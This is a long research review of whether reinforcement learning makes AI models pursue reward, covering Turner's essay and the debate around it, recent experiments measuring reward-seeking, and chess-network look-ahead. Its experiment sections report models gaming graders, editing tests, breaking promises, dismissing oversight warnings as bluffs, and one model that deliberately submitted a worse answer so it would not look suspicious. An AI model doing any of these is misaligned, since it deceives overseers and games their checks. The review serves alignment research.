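Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) takes this further. Turner, who says he once held the view he criticizes, defines a reward optimizer as a system that gets a lot of reward and would reliably choose getting reward over completing the task if it could only do one. For the coding agent, this would mean reliably preferring a passing score on a program it had not repaired to a failing score on one it had. The definition doesn't require an explicit representation of reward or an internal search, so it also covers systems that are not mesa-optimizers.

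Turner claims that deep reinforcement learning will not produce agents that care about their reward primarily and for its own sake. He also claims that a reward function strengthens some of the computations in the network and doesn't really describe what is good, so he proposes replacing the suggestive word "reward" with "cognition-updater".

Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. At those moments, the robot's network is presumably representing the trash, the bin and the movements of its arm, so the updates strengthen computations about those things. Later the robot works out that the button causes the updates. Turner asks why it would now want to press the button itself, since that would only make it press the button more often, and nothing in its training has made it care about that. He contrasts this with a person who eats pizza while thinking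 about how rewarding it will be. Learning then strengthens thoughts about reward, and the person becomes more inclined to act on them. So training can lead to reward optimization, but it does so most directly in an agent that already makes decisions because of reward.

Training selects for policies that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this doesn't specifically favour policies that seek reward, because the selection is equally strong for anything that always accompanies reward in training. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, selecting for reward also selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Similarly, if the tests pass exactly when the program works, a coding agent will earn the same scores whether it wants working programs, passing tests or reward, so selecting on scores alone can't favour any of these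 motives. Turner adds that selecting for something doesn't in general produce agents that pursue it, since evolution selected for inclusive fitness without producing animals that pursue it.

Some theorems guarantee convergence to a policy that is optimal for the reward function, but Turner argues that they don't support the view that training for reward produces a model that pursues it. In value iteration, the algorithm estimates a value for every state and repeatedly passes value back from each state to the states that lead to it. If taking cocaine on the other side of the world carried an enormous reward, its value would eventually spread back to the agent's current state, and the agent would set off to take it. But no practical agent explores thoroughly enough for this to happen, because an agent that tried every action at least once would soon kill itself. If an agent never presses its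 reward button, the algorithm has no experience of button-pressing to reinforce. An intelligent agent that wants trash put away may even avoid the button deliberately, because it can foresee that pressing it would change what it wants.

In a note added in 2023, Turner restricts the claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and do not build a model of the environment for planning. He expects generally intelligent agents to have some weaker, secondary motivation toward reward, as people do. He accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that by definition maximizes reward, would seize control of its reward, but he doubts that real training leads to anything like it. He had not yet analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model. That was a large omission, because such a model has already read about reinforcement learning.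 He later accepted that language models start with a concept of reward, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the outset, and he now thinks reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022. He still doesn't expect ordinary reinforcement learning to produce it spontaneously.

### Would reasoning about reward win?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the main reply in the discussion below Turner's essay. He argued that once a system has a sophisticated understanding of the world, a policy of choosing the actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to outperform a policy of trying to complete the task. He therefore expects gradient descent to select the reward-seeking policy over time. He considers the higher score a strong reason to expect this, even though gradient descent does not always find the best policy.

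The argument depends on reward differing from success at the task during training, and Christiano thinks it nearly always does. Suppose that of 1,000 programming tasks, 20 have faulty tests that reject correct repairs. An agent that tries only to write correct repairs can pass at most 980. An agent that works out what the tests will accept could pass all 1,000. Turner's point about things that accompany reward applies to the 980 tasks, but on the other 20 training favours the agent that thinks about the tests. Christiano concludes that limited exploration won't lead an agent to value the task over reward unless the reward function matches the task perfectly in practice, which he calls an extremely strong condition.

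Steve Byrnes, who studies the brain as a reinforcement-learning system, disagreed about the condition. He said that reward and task completion may well go together in the first few examples an agent meets. The agent might then come to want either or both, and he thinks it is hard to predict which. If it comes to want task completion and is by then smart and aware of its situation, it may avoid cases where the two diverge, just as Byrnes avoids highly addictive drugs. Lukas Finnveden replied that this is plausible if the two diverge only in rare, dramatic cases, such as when the AI could take control of its reward, but less plausible if they diverge slightly all the time. That would happen where human raters score the answers and the AI can almost always do a little better by considering what the rater will like. Byrnes agreed, other things being equal, but noted that other features of training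 can favour a policy that earns slightly less reward.

In another exchange below the essay, Wei Dai imagined an agent that receives its reward as an input, becomes curious about the number and asks itself whether trying to increase it would be good. The agent might at first answer "bad", but Dai argued that a small change to the weights that made "good" more likely would lead to more reward, so training should push in that direction. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner had helped to shape the essay, objected that if the agent never answers "good", there is no gradient toward doing so.

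In the two-action example, let p be the probability of the reward-minded answer and d the extra reward it earns over the alternative. Averaged over the two actions, one training step changes the score of the reward-minded answer by α·p(1 − p)·d. If p is 0.5, then p(1 − p) is 0.25. If p is 0.001, it is about 0.001, so learning starts about 250 times more slowly. If p is exactly zero, learning never starts, which is Pope's point. But a softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, and in a large network an update made in one situation also changes what the network does in others. So Wei Dai's process can usually begin, but it may be too slow to matter before training ends or some other habit takes hold.

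The formula also shows where each side's argument is strongest. Turner's robot has a very small p because it has no notion of reward when training begins, and d is also close to zero if its trainer is careful about when to press the button. A pretrained language model that has read thousands of pages about graders and benchmarks starts with a larger p, and loosely written tests increase d. The coding agent in the first section is closer to Christiano's case than to Turner's robot.

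### Agents that plan

Turner answered Christiano with another example. An agent has learned to seek raspberries, each of which brought a reward of 1, and it now faces a maze containing a blueberry with a reward of 100. If the agent understands its training, it can foresee that eating the blueberry would turn it into an agent that seeks blueberries and gets fewer raspberries. So it stays out of the maze, and the training data never include the experience that would change the agent.

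Jacob Cannell thought it strange that this agent could predict how rewards would alter its weights yet make no use of its predictions of the rewards themselves. He said any sensible agent that plans with a model of its environment would go for the blueberry unless it had some other reason not to, and he was prepared to bet that EfficientZero, a game-playing program that learns such a model and plans with it, would do so. He granted that people often avoid drugs, but attributed this to their long-term planning, which he thinks aims more at what he calls empowerment than at pleasure. Turner replied that long before people knew the brain had a reward system, they noticed that indulging a vice strengthens it.

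Such an agent's choice depends on how it ranks its plans. If it ranks them by predicted reward, the blueberry outscores a raspberry 100 to 1. If it ranks them by a value estimate learned from experience with raspberries, it may well undervalue the blueberry. Many planning systems combine the two, adding up predicted rewards for the first few steps and using a learned value estimate beyond that. Their choice depends on how many steps away the blueberry is and how well the estimate carries over to a new kind of berry.

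The podcast host Daniel Filan tested Turner's view with a story about an AI that is rewarded for human approval. Training first strengthens honest and friendly behaviour. When the AI later becomes able to see that deceiving people would bring more approval, it avoids deception so as not to acquire a taste for it. Filan doubted the story because training in a complicated environment should also reinforce the habit of trying new things in case they turn out well. This habit would push the AI toward whatever earns the most reward in the situations it knows how to reach. Turner expected the habit to become more selective over time, and gave himself as an example, saying he is curious about mathematics and art but not about a life of crime.

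Even if the claim is restricted to model-free training methods, the trained network may still plan or adapt. Suppose a network repeatedly chooses between two levers, only one of which gives a reward, and that the rewarded lever changes from time to time. If the network has no memory, it learns to pull whichever lever was rewarded during training and keeps pulling it after a switch. If it has a memory and receives the rewards of its recent pulls as input, the same policy-gradient training can teach it to change levers after a few unrewarded pulls, even once its weights are frozen. The network then adjusts to reward in a way that the training algorithm does not. It is hard to say whether this network is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because his definition requires a choice between pulling the right lever and getting the reward, and here they are the same thing.

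Byrnes, who was discussing agents that plan, would have limited the essay to a particular class of algorithms and changed the claim that the agent won't try to maximize reward to say that it won't necessarily do so. This is the most defensible version of the claim. The arithmetic of the training step supports it, as do the examples of agents that end up seeking reward and of agents that don't.

### How much of the dispute is about words?

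Chris van Merwijk, another co-author of the paper on mesa-optimizers, said that he and his co-authors had already made Turner's basic point. Their account of how a network might deceive its trainers makes sense only if reward works by reinforcing computations that are already in the network. He asked what would change if one called the reward function an objective that affects behaviour only through reinforcement, instead of denying that it is an objective. Turner compared calling reward an objective to describing a blue cake as red. They agreed about what happens to the weights, so this part of their dispute was about the word "objective".

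The word might still mislead people, but the two sides disagreed about how many it had misled. Evan Hubinger held that most serious alignment researchers already understood the distinction, since the 2019 paper stated that nobody knows how to get an agent that optimizes a specified reward. Turner reported that a senior researcher had made the mistake when asked what a particular kind of training would produce, and had then acknowledged it. Turner later reread *Utility ≠ Reward* and concluded that at least some people had understood the point earlier than he had thought.

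Richard Ngo, who had also written about goals in reinforcement learning, thought Turner had stated the claim far too strongly. Ngo distinguished the training algorithm's optimization target from the policy's, and avoided speaking of the "agent's" target because the phrase could mean either. He predicted that most specialists would give sensible answers if asked in those terms, and complained that the title of Turner's essay implies there is only one target. *Reward is Enough* illustrates the confusion. It proposes that maximizing reward is enough to produce most of the abilities we associate with intelligence. Turner at first called this plainly wrong. Ngo pointed out that the proposal could be true of the training process whether or not the resulting policy aims at reward, and Turner provisionally withdrew his criticism.

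In his reply, Ngo also argued that sufficiently intelligent policies will have the concept of reward, because they will know a good deal about machine learning and their own situation. Turner agreed, but said that having the concept does not make reward a final goal, something wanted for its own sake. Ngo answered that if reward becomes important as a means to other things, that is some reason to think an agent could come to want it for its own sake, since the line between means and final goals is blurred even in people.

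They also drew different practical lessons. Turner advises researchers to stop looking for reward functions that would be safe to maximize and instead study how training builds good motivations. Ngo thinks that improving reward functions is still one of the best ways to build them. If developers reward an agent for lying to them, they should expect a less honest agent, and a grader that catches more lies should help. Turner accepted this for obvious cases but doubted that we know in general which changes to a reward function improve the resulting motivations. His doubt seems justified when a change also gives the model something new to learn about the grader, because the model can respond to a stricter check by lying less or by lying more carefully.

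### Reward as the researchers' target

Reward is an optimization target for the people who develop reinforcement-learning methods. They compare algorithms by how much reward the trained policies earn, keep the better ones and publish the results. They also care about other things, including how much computing power and data a method needs and whether it works for many kinds of task. Within those limits, they are trying to build a process that maximizes whatever reward function they give it. A policy may still have no interest in reward, even if people chose its training method because it produces policies that earn more reward.

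This weakens the argument from exploration. Turner is right that the convergence theorems don't apply to an agent that never tries most of its options, but developers will notice if a method leaves policies scoring far below what they could reach, and they will look for one that explores better. A policy trained with a method that researchers have refined for years to get the highest possible scores will probably behave more like a reward maximizer than one trained with a simple method chosen for convenience. So the other habits of agents trained with older or cruder methods are limited evidence about how later agents will behave.

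It does not follow that researchers select for reward optimizers as Turner defines them. A developer who found that a policy had overwritten its own score would treat this as a bug, because the score no longer measured what she wanted. Researchers select for high scores they believe are genuine, so the shortcuts that survive are mostly ones they fail to notice.

### What each side predicts

Some people predict that powerful AIs will pursue reward for its own sake, others expect a mixture of habits that depend on context, and still others expect an almost arbitrary long-term goal. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that these predictions all share a justification, which is that an AI with the predicted motivation would behave in ways that reinforcement learning strongly favours. If so, high scores in training are not evidence for one motivation over another,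 and favouring one prediction requires some other reason.

Turner and Christiano can both explain why an agent writes the expected answers to the tests into its program instead of repairing it. Turner can say that such shortcuts passed earlier tests and training reinforced them, while Christiano can say that the agent worked out what the tests would accept. A test with an unfamiliar grader that has an unfamiliar weakness would be more informative. If agents go on doing what training reinforced, they should mostly miss the weakness, or find it only where it resembles an old one. If training has taught them to work out what earns reward, they should look for the weakness and use it, and do so more often as they become more capable.

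The two sides differ most clearly when an agent can get reward without doing the task. Turner predicts that agents from ordinary reinforcement learning won't reliably do so. Cannell's planning agent should, if it ranks plans by predicted reward and foresees the result. Christiano's argument gives reason to expect the same if the agent takes "reward" to mean the number that the algorithm uses. But his argument is also compatible with an agent that thinks constantly about what graders like and has no interest in the number once the grader is gone. Such an agent would support much of what Christiano said about training without being a reward optimizer under Turner's definition.

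Redwood Research describes an experiment, called an honest test, to test for this. Developers put the model in an isolated container, give it real control over its weights and training, and truthfully tell it so. A model that cares only about reward in the current attempt should, in theory, set its reward to the maximum, even if it expects the developers to withdraw it afterwards. A model that earned high rewards in training only to gain influence later should behave well, because it wants the developers to release it. A model that simply cares about its tasks should also behave well, so passing the test would not distinguish these two. A model that does seek reward might behave well too if it suspects that the developers will step in as soon as it touches the reward. Training the model on its failures could make the test useless, because the model might learn not to believe the developers'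 offer while still wanting the reward.

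## What do experiments on recent language models show?

As the previous section explained, an agent that aims to write working programs and one that aims for its grader's approval behave alike whenever the grader approves of working programs. Adding training tasks where the two goals call for different behavior may not help. It would help with the maze agent, because an agent that runs to red things loses reward once engineers move the red objects away from the exit. But an agent that works out what its grader rewards can do so on the new tasks too, so it keeps its score and training doesn't correct it. To distinguish the two programming agents, an experimenter has to make the agent believe that its grader rewards something other than what its developers want.

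*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) came from a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be the scorer in training, the scorer of a later test or a monitor that watches the model in use. An agent that earns a high score without any notion of a grader doesn't count as reward-seeking.

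Højmark and colleagues' definition covers models that seek approval for any reason. One model might value approval for its own sake, while another might seek it to keep developers from modifying it or to gain influence later. Both count as reward-seekers because both do what they think the grader wants as long as someone is grading. The definition is therefore broader than Turner's, which requires the model to prefer reward to completing the task.

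### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues avoided the obvious way to run the test, stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because the claims they needed were false and often silly, and a capable model would probably not believe them. One such claim was that OpenAI's leadership insists on one kind of loop. A model may also recognize the set-up as a test and do what it thinks the testers want. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 recognized the test and, for this reason, submitted code in the style the user preferred.

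The researchers instead used synthetic document finetuning. A language model writes thousands of articles, memos and transcripts from an imaginary world in which some claim is true. The researchers then train the model under test to predict this text, as in its original training, and it comes to treat the claim as a fact. The documents describe what a grader or another party prefers but never show an AI acting on that preference, because the model could then just imitate the behavior. Each claim took about 4,600 documents, or roughly ten million tokens, the pieces of text that models read.

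The preferences were about three choices of Python style with no right answer: whether to build a list with a single expression (a list comprehension) or an explicit loop, whether to put text in single or double quotes, and whether to catch errors and carry on or let them stop the program.

At first the researchers taught each model about only one party, and the results were ambiguous. A model that learns that its grader likes comprehensions, and then writes more of them, may be pleasing the grader. It may also have inferred that users like them. A model that the team had deliberately trained to please OpenAI's leadership went further. After training on documents about a fictional European law in favour of comprehensions, it reasoned that the leadership must endorse European law, and wrote comprehensions. So the researchers set two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns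 that the grader (G) prefers a feature f and that, say, the users (D) prefer its opposite, ¬f. A second copy learns the reverse. With R standing for how often a copy's programs show the feature, the measure is

gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f)

If the first copy writes comprehensions in 90% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows the users has a negative gap, and a model that ignores both has a gap of about zero. For most comparisons the team converts each rate to log-odds, the logarithm of the rate divided by one minus the rate, because a feature that appears 98% of the time can rise by at most two points. On this scale, going from 98% to 99% counts about as much as going from 50% to 67%, since both roughly double the odds.

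To check the method, the team finetuned three copies of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one the users and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right party every time. When the feature was comprehensions, the grader-pleasing copy favored the grader over the users by 81 points. On three other sets of tasks, however, the user-pleasing copy leaned slightly toward the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the copy rather than the measure, because the original model already leaned toward the grader and this finetuning had worked least well. That is plausible, and the copy did move toward the users compared with the original. But they offered this explanation after seeing the result, and the measure could evidently miss a weak preference.

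### Siding with the grader as training continues

The team then studied o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. They used four checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at successive points in training. All four came from a reinforcement-learning run aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. They finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style features, two directions and the six possible pairings of grader, users, leadership and European law.

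Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from early to late checkpoints, whichever party the grader was set against. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had merely become better at absorbing documents, or more obedient to any authority they had read about, those gaps should have grown too. The grader's gap grew clearly on short tasks and on one agentic set, but the results were mixed on two of the other main sets, and the researchers don't know why.

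This comes close to the test proposed in the previous section, in which a grader has an unfamiliar preference. Training can't have reinforced both single and double quotes as the way to please a grader, yet the model moves toward whichever one it believes the grader likes. Habits that earned reward in the past would not produce this behavior unless one of them was to find out what the grader likes and do it.

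A second experiment replaced style with honesty. In the test, called Broken Promises Coding, the model needs a restricted tool to finish a programming task and can get access only by promising a supervisor never to use it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and a leadership that demands honesty. The other set reversed the two. The share of runs in which the model broke its promise was:

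| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader wants the task finished changed almost nothing, as though the model had already assumed this. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more salient regardless of how they described the grader. Some of the fall to 9% may have the same cause, but the gap between the two copies is harder to explain this way, because both were given a lot of text about honesty. The pattern also appeared in a second test, in which the model can succeed only by falsifying a regulatory report.

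The measure also gave the expected result on two models that had learned to pass coding tasks by editing the test files while Redwood Research trained them with reinforcement learning. Averaged over the pairings with the grader, the gap for comprehensions was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that cheats. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood separately had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned to cheat more strongly than Kimi. The documents never mention editing test files, so training on one kind of cheat seems to have made these models more responsive to graders in general.

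### A number, a hint and a dispute

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a much simpler test of checkpoints from the same kind of training. The prompt asks for, say, an even number, but also contains a field indicating that an odd number will earn the reward. The gaming rate is how often the model follows this hint. The researchers used such a simple test because they had first thought the models were trying to work out whether a test was real, but then noticed that the models mostly seemed to reason about how someone would grade them.

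The late checkpoint gamed more than both the early one and the version of o3 that OpenAI released. It followed the hint when the field was called a score or a grade, but not when it was called a cost or a loss, so it was not just following any conspicuous instruction. Telling the model that exploiting the hint would be misaligned, and that the researchers didn't want it, did not reduce the rate to zero. When the hint was written in Brainfuck, a programming language designed to be almost unreadable, the model decoded it by reasoning alone and then exploited it. A warning that a human would review the reasoning behind any violation did not stop it either. In some runs the model concluded that the warning was a bluff because there would be too much data for anyone to read.

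People disagreed about what the gaming shows about the model's aims. Many who saw the results concluded that o3 at this stage only wanted reward for the current task, which would make it less worrying than a model with plans of its own. One of the researchers disagreed and wrote, "we can't tell what it is". A commenter answered that the environment works rather like the honest test that Redwood Research describes. The commenter argued that a model hoping to gain influence after its release would be foolish to reveal itself over a number, so a model that games the environment anyway is probably close to a pure reward-seeker.

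The researcher replied that nothing in training up to that point had penalized the model for looking misaligned. A model with a long-term aim could have learned early on that seeking reward works, and kept doing it without reconsidering the aim each time. It might also judge correctly that developers who catch it gaming a toy problem won't respond with expensive retraining. The researcher did not believe that this model was pursuing a hidden long-term goal, because it could not yet carry out long tasks, but objected to treating loose evidence of reward-seeking as proof that the model had no further goal.

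They also disagreed about why the released o3 games less. The commenter doubted that OpenAI had trained on anything like the toy problem, and thought the lower rate suggested that safety training had changed more than the model's skill at spotting traps. The researcher said that o3 still exploits tests in real use, and that its reasoning shows it often behaves better when it suspects an evaluation. Both explanations could account for part of the drop, and the gaming rate alone can't show how much each contributed. The commenter's inference from foolishness is the weaker argument, because it assumes that the model weighs its long-term interests coherently, but the transcripts show long, tangled reasoning that reaches almost any conclusion.

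### Rewarding the right answer for the wrong reasons

In the experiments described so far, the reward could have favoured cheating. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* removes that possibility. The study gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems in which one visible test case was wrong, so a program could pass every test only by treating that case specially. A system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before the user's request, urged the model to pass the tests even by special-casing, and the model did so 28% of the time. The study sampled ten attempts per problem and kept only honest solutions, checked by another model and by hand, which left 146 examples. It then finetuned the model on these examples with the encouragement to cheat removed from the prompt, a step the paper calls re-contextualization.

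On new problems of the same kind, the finetuned model cheated significantly more often than the original. Finetuning on the same honest examples with the prompt left in place reduced cheating, as one would expect. The increase probably came from the reasoning before the honest answers. Half of the examples mention the test cases, 32% state an intention to pass them and 20% note that one is wrong. Finetuning reinforced this reasoning along with the solution, just as a policy-gradient step reinforces all forty of an agent's commands. The model learned to think about the tests, which sometimes led it to cheat on new problems.

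Results were more mixed in other models. Training on the same examples raised cheating in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which cheated often before training. All three still cheated more than versions trained with the prompt intact. Models already inclined to cheat presumably learned more from the examples' honest endings than from their reasoning.

The experiment used supervised finetuning on selected examples, not reinforcement learning with a live reward, and tested only one kind of task. Nobody had trained a model on the answers without the reasoning. Several readers asked for this test, and the authors agreed it would be valuable. One reader distinguished the claim that the reasoning a model writes affects what it learns from the claim that the hidden causes of its output do. The experiment supports the first claim. Turner, who had suggested that perfect labels might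 still go wrong, saw the result as a success for his view that reward strengthens whatever computation led to it, but that view is closer to the second claim. Finetuning pushes the weights toward the easiest way of producing the same text, which may not be how the model first produced it.

According to the paper, this mechanism probably doesn't explain why commercial models cheat today. But the paper shows that selecting for honest outcomes can make a model less honest, so a clean training record is weaker evidence of a model's honesty than developers might hope.

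### Better scores from a coin toss

A model may improve even when its reward is uninformative. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with rewards assigned at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when it was rewarded for correct answers.

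In the simple formula from the previous section, random rewards should have no effect on average. Suppose the policy picks repair A with probability 0.73 and repair B with probability 0.27, and both earn the same reward on average. Choosing A raises A's score in proportion to 0.27, and choosing B lowers it in proportion to 0.73. Weighted by how often each choice happens, these changes are 0.73 × 0.27 and −0.27 × 0.73, which cancel. Shao and colleagues used a more elaborate method, GRPO, which limits, or clips, how far a round of updates can change the probability of an answer. They argue that clipping disrupts this cancellation and favours what the model already did often. For example, Qwen often reasoned in program code without running it, and under uninformative rewards the frequency of this habit rose from 65% to over 90%.

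The gains often failed to appear in other model families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2, and later work has disputed the explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with imperfect checkers, notes that the improvement largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics exam. It describes two alternatives to the clipping explanation. The first is that Qwen had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1, and only correct rewards gave stable gains on an uncontaminated benchmark. The second is that the clipping bias is too small to matter and the strength of the starting model decides the outcome. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that random rewards with clipping mainly change the policy's entropy, meaning how widely it spreads probability over possible answers.

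Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised a more basic problem. They found discrepancies between the scores that this and similar papers report for models and those in official releases and standardized evaluations. If a paper's score for a model before training is below the model's ordinary performance, part of the gain after training is only a return to that level. They argue that a model said to have improved through training should at least beat the untrained version with a good prompt.

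*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the mathematics problems with strings of random tokens and again assigned rewards by coin toss. The result depended sharply on whether the random string came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. The paper concludes that a prompt can draw out useful behaviour that chance updates then reinforce, even when the reward carries no information about correctness. It is still unclear which explanation is right, and more than one may be.

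Whatever the explanation, the model can't have made these gains by learning to pursue reward, because no behaviour in the experiment earned more reward than any other. A developer who saw only the rising score might well have said the model was trying harder to be right. Most of the optimization had happened earlier, in the training that taught the model mathematics, and the later stage mainly made the model use that ability more often.

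### Is exploiting a test the same as valuing reward?

After reports of models cheating on tests, many people asked Turner whether this refuted his 2022 essay. In December 2025 he replied that "reward hacking" covers two things. In reward optimization, an AI tries to raise the reward for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the code that computes it. In specification gaming, it finds an unintended output that scores well, such as a program that stores the expected answers. He said his essay was about reward optimization, and that almost all the cases researchers have observed are specification gaming. He cited an experiment in which Anthropic led its model Claude by stages toward editing its own reward function, which Claude did in 8 of 33,000 trials.

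Readers questioned how sharp Turner's distinction is. One recalled a model that was supposed to make a function run faster and overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. Another considered the timer an input to the reward function, like a camera, rather than part of it, but granted that there would be edge cases. A third thought that models like o3 want to "solve the task" in a sense closer to what training rewards than to what people intend, and that this could make reinforcement learning unsafe for much the same reasons even if no model ever tampers with its reward. This last point makes Turner's distinction less reassuring but does not undermine it.

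Turner also made a testable forecast, which would be wrong if a published result showed a system that meets three conditions. When offered a clear choice, the system must, more than 70% of the time and across varied tasks, choose a higher reward signal over completing the task. This behaviour must come from ordinary reinforcement learning, without instructions or examples that teach the system to maximize reward. The system must also try to influence the signal itself, by tampering with it or deceiving whatever assigns it.

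The 2026 results meet the second condition, at least for o3, but not the others. The late checkpoint's 87% is above his threshold, but there the model broke a promise in order to complete the task, so it gave up honesty, not the task. In the style experiments, the program works whichever quotes it uses. The toy environment comes closest, because the model gives up what the user asked for in order to get what the field rewards. That nearly fits the definition in Turner's 2022 essay, but it does not fit the forecast, because the task is a single artificial one and the model earns its reward by choosing a number, without interfering with the grader. Højmark and colleagues mention a case closer to deception, from Anthropic's tests of a model called Claude Mythos, though one case does not show a reliable preference. The model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a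 deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

So the forecast stands, but Turner's broader picture needs adjusting. He noted that researchers then lacked data on models that choose actions because of reward without tampering with anything. He listed several innocent or ambiguous readings of a model's remark that it should do something "to get higher reward". The phrase might be a loose way of saying "to do well" or a stereotype of AI picked up in pretraining. It might also describe a step toward some other goal, or a goal in itself. The contrastive experiments are evidence against the first reading, because a loose phrase would not change the code when beliefs about the grader change. They also suggest that a pretraining stereotype isn't the whole explanation, since the gap grew across o3 checkpoints that all had the same pretraining. They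 don't show whether higher reward was a goal in itself or a step toward another goal.

### What the experiments can attribute to the model

During synthetic document finetuning, no grader scores the model's code and no example shows it which style to use. When its style then shifts toward the grader's supposed preference, rewards for that style can't have caused the shift. The model must have connected a fact about the grader with its own choice of code. In the terms of Kenton and colleagues, the trained model adapts to information about the consequences of its actions, which their frozen policies don't do. This sensitivity is therefore a property of the trained model, while the growth of the gap between checkpoints is an effect of the reinforcement-learning run that produced them.

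Finetuning changes the weights, so the network being tested is not quite the network in question. Højmark and colleagues assume that the documents altered only the intended beliefs, and they did not compare the models before and after on a broad range of unrelated prompts. They also had to adjust the recipe repeatedly before it worked, so they can't say what the absence of a gap would mean. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used about 56,000 synthetic documents to teach a model that exploiting flawed tests is compatible with being well aligned. This was meant to keep training on such exploits from causing wider misbehaviour, but it didn't. A finetuned belief that changes a model's quotation marks may therefore be too weak to change how the model interprets its own conduct.

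The evidence of growth comes from one run of one family of models, on mostly short coding tasks. The checkpoints had no safety training, although the published gpt-oss-120b also tended to favor the grader. An untested authority, such as OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, might influence the models more than any grader.

The experiments also don't show how the model gets from its belief to its code. In the team's tests with graders described in the prompt, two o3 checkpoints wrote out reasoning about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So in at least some runs, the model acted for the grader without writing out any such reasoning. It might have weighed its options silently, or training might have made pleasing graders a reflex.

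## Do trained networks run a search of their own?

A network that searches works out the best answer case by case, which is called direct optimization. A network can instead learn a mapping from situations to good answers, which is called amortized optimization because the heavy computation was done in advance, during training. As Hubinger pointed out, the two kinds of network can act identically in training, so to tell them apart researchers have to look at what a network computes between receiving its input and producing its answer.

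A network runs a search of its own if it represents several options, evaluates them, and chooses between them based on the evaluation. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, use nearly this definition. They allow the options to be unfinished plans and the evaluation to be rough. They also distinguish search from having a plan, which is only a sequence of future actions. A driver taking her usual route to work has a plan, even if she hasn't compared routes for years.

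Researchers look for these things with probes and interventions. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some fact, such as a future move, from the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not be using it. To test whether it is, researchers change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. They can copy in activations from a run on a slightly different input, which is called activation patching, or add a vector that stands for some plan or concept, which is called steering.

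### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, a leading neural chess engine, normally combines a network with a separate tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed that search and studied the policy network, which processes a position once and gives each legal move a probability. Without search, the network still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It is a transformer, like most language models, and it handles each of the 64 squares the way a language model handles a piece of text, so researchers can study what it computes at a particular square.

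Jenner and colleagues collected about 22,500 puzzles that have a single winning line and that Leela solves but a smaller version of it does not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If Leela looks ahead, what it computes at h4 should affect its choice of the knight move. To test this, they slightly altered each position in a way that changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the smaller network. They then copied Leela's activations on the altered position into its run on the original, one square at a time.

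In the network's middle layers, the square where the player's second move would land strongly influenced the network's choice of first move. Patching that square in layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential of the squares with no special role in the puzzle had an average effect of 0.55.

They also traced how the information travels. The network is a transformer, which moves information between squares through attention heads, and each head assigns a weight to every pair of squares. One head often carries information from the landing square of the player's second move back to that of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that single weight to zero lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.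 Other heads link squares that a knight, a bishop or a rook could move between, and seem to compute what a piece would do after it arrived. A probe on the trained network identified the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy.

This is strong evidence that the network uses future moves, at least in difficult tactical positions. It is not yet evidence of search, because Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line and did not test whether the network compares it with others. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined this using 609 puzzles chosen for studying alternative moves. Corrupting the squares that matter to one sequence of moves often led the network to choose the other sequence. A network that compares lines would do this, but so would one in which two learned patterns compete and the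 corruption removes the cue for one of them.

Cruz also found traces of moves up to seven half-moves ahead, though the probe's accuracy at that distance was low. The mechanisms varied with the type of puzzle. The head that Jenner and colleagues identified matters most when the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to, and much less otherwise. This looks more like several specialized look-ahead routines than one general procedure.

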